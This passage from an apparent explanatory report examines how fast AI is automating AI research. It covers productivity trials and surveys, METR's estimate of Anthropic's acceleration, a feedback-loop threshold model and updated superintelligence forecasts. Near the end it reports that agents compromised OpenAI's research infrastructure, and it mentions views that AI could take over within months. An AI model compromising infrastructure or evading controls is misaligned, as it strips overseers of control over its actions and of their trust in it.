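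These were all cases where the researcher had chosen a poor next step. In another 127 cases, the researcher's next step was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often suggest a better step when the researcher has chosen badly, but it seldom does so otherwise.

Anthropic published a broader measurement in September. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed by itself, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the true speed-up could be larger.

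### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, so they would finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this kind of reasoning to ask what Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase in code implies. He was giving a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree. Eightfold is far more than double, so Anthropic's engineers must now be writing much more code for each project.

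Some of the extra code is useful because it lets people build tools and test ideas that used to take too much work to be worthwhile. If code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code would lead to about 2.8 times the research. But much of the extra code may be worth little. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this as a reason to think that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

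Finishing more tasks doesn't guarantee faster progress either. An agent can flawlessly run an experiment that tests a bad idea, and a good idea may have to wait for chips. Estimates of how much these limits matter vary widely. Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to become roughly 40 times as productive for AI progress to go twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5 times, and a model from the AI Futures Project implies about 8. By Redwood Research's estimate, a real fourfold gain in staff productivity would already have nearly doubled the speed of AI progress, which is one reason it is sceptical of reports of such a gain.

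### From the 2025 trial to the 2026 surveys

In the best-known experiment on AI and productivity, run in 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on open-source software and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

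METR then started a larger trial, with about 40 developers according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), but could not get reliable results. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) explains that many developers had come to depend on AI and refused to work without it, even for the trial. Some people reported an 18% gain from this trial, but METR considered the data too compromised to support that figure. A trial will tend to understate the benefit of AI if the people who benefit most refuse to take part.

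Researchers have since relied mainly on surveys. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, people estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic had asked 130 of its research staff in March to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's earlier findings.

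Anthropic had used a staff survey in a risk report the month before. METR (2026) reviewed that report and judged the survey very weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. So the surveys are good evidence that AI now helps, but they can't reliably show whether the gain is 1.5-fold or 4-fold.

### Whether AI is improving faster

Another approach is to measure how quickly new models improve, rather than productivity. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying these scores and other internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

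*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

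Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. It wrote in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold,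 although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was doing very little AI research then. A new training method can apparently nearly double the pace by itself, and someone looking only at the scores could mistake the next such method for an intelligence explosion.

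The result also depends on when the new trend is assumed to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two of Anthropic's calculations from the spring. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it came with the next version, Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.28. The second figure rests almost entirely on one unusually good model, Mythos Preview. METR's estimate, which uses several more months of data, is close to the lower figure.

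### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The self-improvement loop can sustain itself only if progress speeds up without more staff or chips. Laboratories have been adding both quickly, so a doubled pace of progress doesn't show that the loop can do this.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate in September 2026 how close the loop is to that point. In their model, growth accelerates by itself if three factors multiply to more than 1:

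returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the last factor at 6.5 because the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute goes up 2.7-fold, and they assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

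They estimated the actual gain from the 16-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has risen by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise, so the loop seems too weak to sustain itself.

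This conclusion is fragile, because other reasonable figures change both numbers a lot. For example, Epoch AI's newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year would roughly halve the threshold. But making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort, since experiments also need chips. If labour makes up a third of research effort, in line with an estimate of its share of the cost of developing models, effort rises only about 1.6-fold.

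| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% |

The loop is above the threshold only in the second row, which uses the staff's fourfold estimate without adjustment. That row also assumes that research inputs still triple each year, although companies now use far more computing power to run AI researchers. On this evidence, the loop was probably not self-sustaining in the first half of 2026.

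The gain per point could have risen recently even though it averaged 9%. Suppose the first 8 of those 16 points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next 8 raised that to 4 times. The gain would have been about 3% per point in the first half and 15% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since a slightly better model helps little when it can't do research at all and much more when it can do most of it.

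Another way to estimate the gain is to treat a more capable AI as equivalent to extra copies of a weaker one. Older data suggest that one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up half of research spending at the higher estimate and all of it at the lower one. No company publishes this share, but it is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July that the fraction of its research computing power used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

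METR's later findings suggest that the loop has become stronger since the spring, but they don't show that it has passed the threshold. METR measured how fast models improve while staff, chips and data all grow, whereas the threshold concerns what would happen if those stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it with newer systems.

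### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

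They disagreed about how hard it would be. People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. People at the companies said they had watched past objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies attract believers and have investors to impress, and some academics admitted that colleagues might think they were cranks if they talked about an intelligence explosion.

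Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but AI models tend to learn what is typical. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

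Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. Some said that AI would have to discover new algorithms or succeed in mathematics competitions, and it has since done both. Others were waiting for AI to handle 40-hour projects. At the time, the best systems could manage software tasks of one or two hours. By spring 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure. The interviews can't show what most AI researchers believe, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the selection wasn't random. But the evidence since then has mostly moved in the direction the company researchers expected, at least on AI's ability to carry out research.

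### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had initially gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate the group later revised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

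Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a great deal in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

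METR's report was their most important evidence. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then made several new forecasts:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
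| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automated work at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Adjust the group's full model to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date when it is also fitted to a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

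The forecasts agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on a few months of data from one company. Some of that data consists of the staff estimates that METR distrusts. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3. In that case, with the same 80% share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is much less alarming. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had failed.

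Others have also moved towards earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual rise, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's findings make those numbers look too low, but they don't justify confidence in a particular month of 2027.

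### What today's systems lack

The minds in the argument could do a human researcher's whole job, including deciding what is worth studying, which is what today's systems do worst. Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude can already do a lot of this work.

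By Amdahl's law, if setting the direction takes up 5% of research and people can't do it any faster, automating everything else could make research at most 20 times as fast. At that rate, five years of progress would take three months, which would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. But research couldn't get any faster than that unless AI took over the remaining 5% too. The limit could be lower in practice, because human judgment may take up a growing share of the work. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

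Today's systems also can't learn from each day's work as a brain-like mind would. This slows recursive self-improvement but doesn't stop it, since each new model can learn from what its predecessors did. Today's systems need many examples to learn, but this matters less in AI research than it would in medicine or business, because they can generate examples by running code.

Unreliable behaviour may slow the loop more. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down its training system, restored it with new restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. When it tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing power they used for this kind of work fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other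 models, but work on the most capable models slowed because people couldn't yet trust them.
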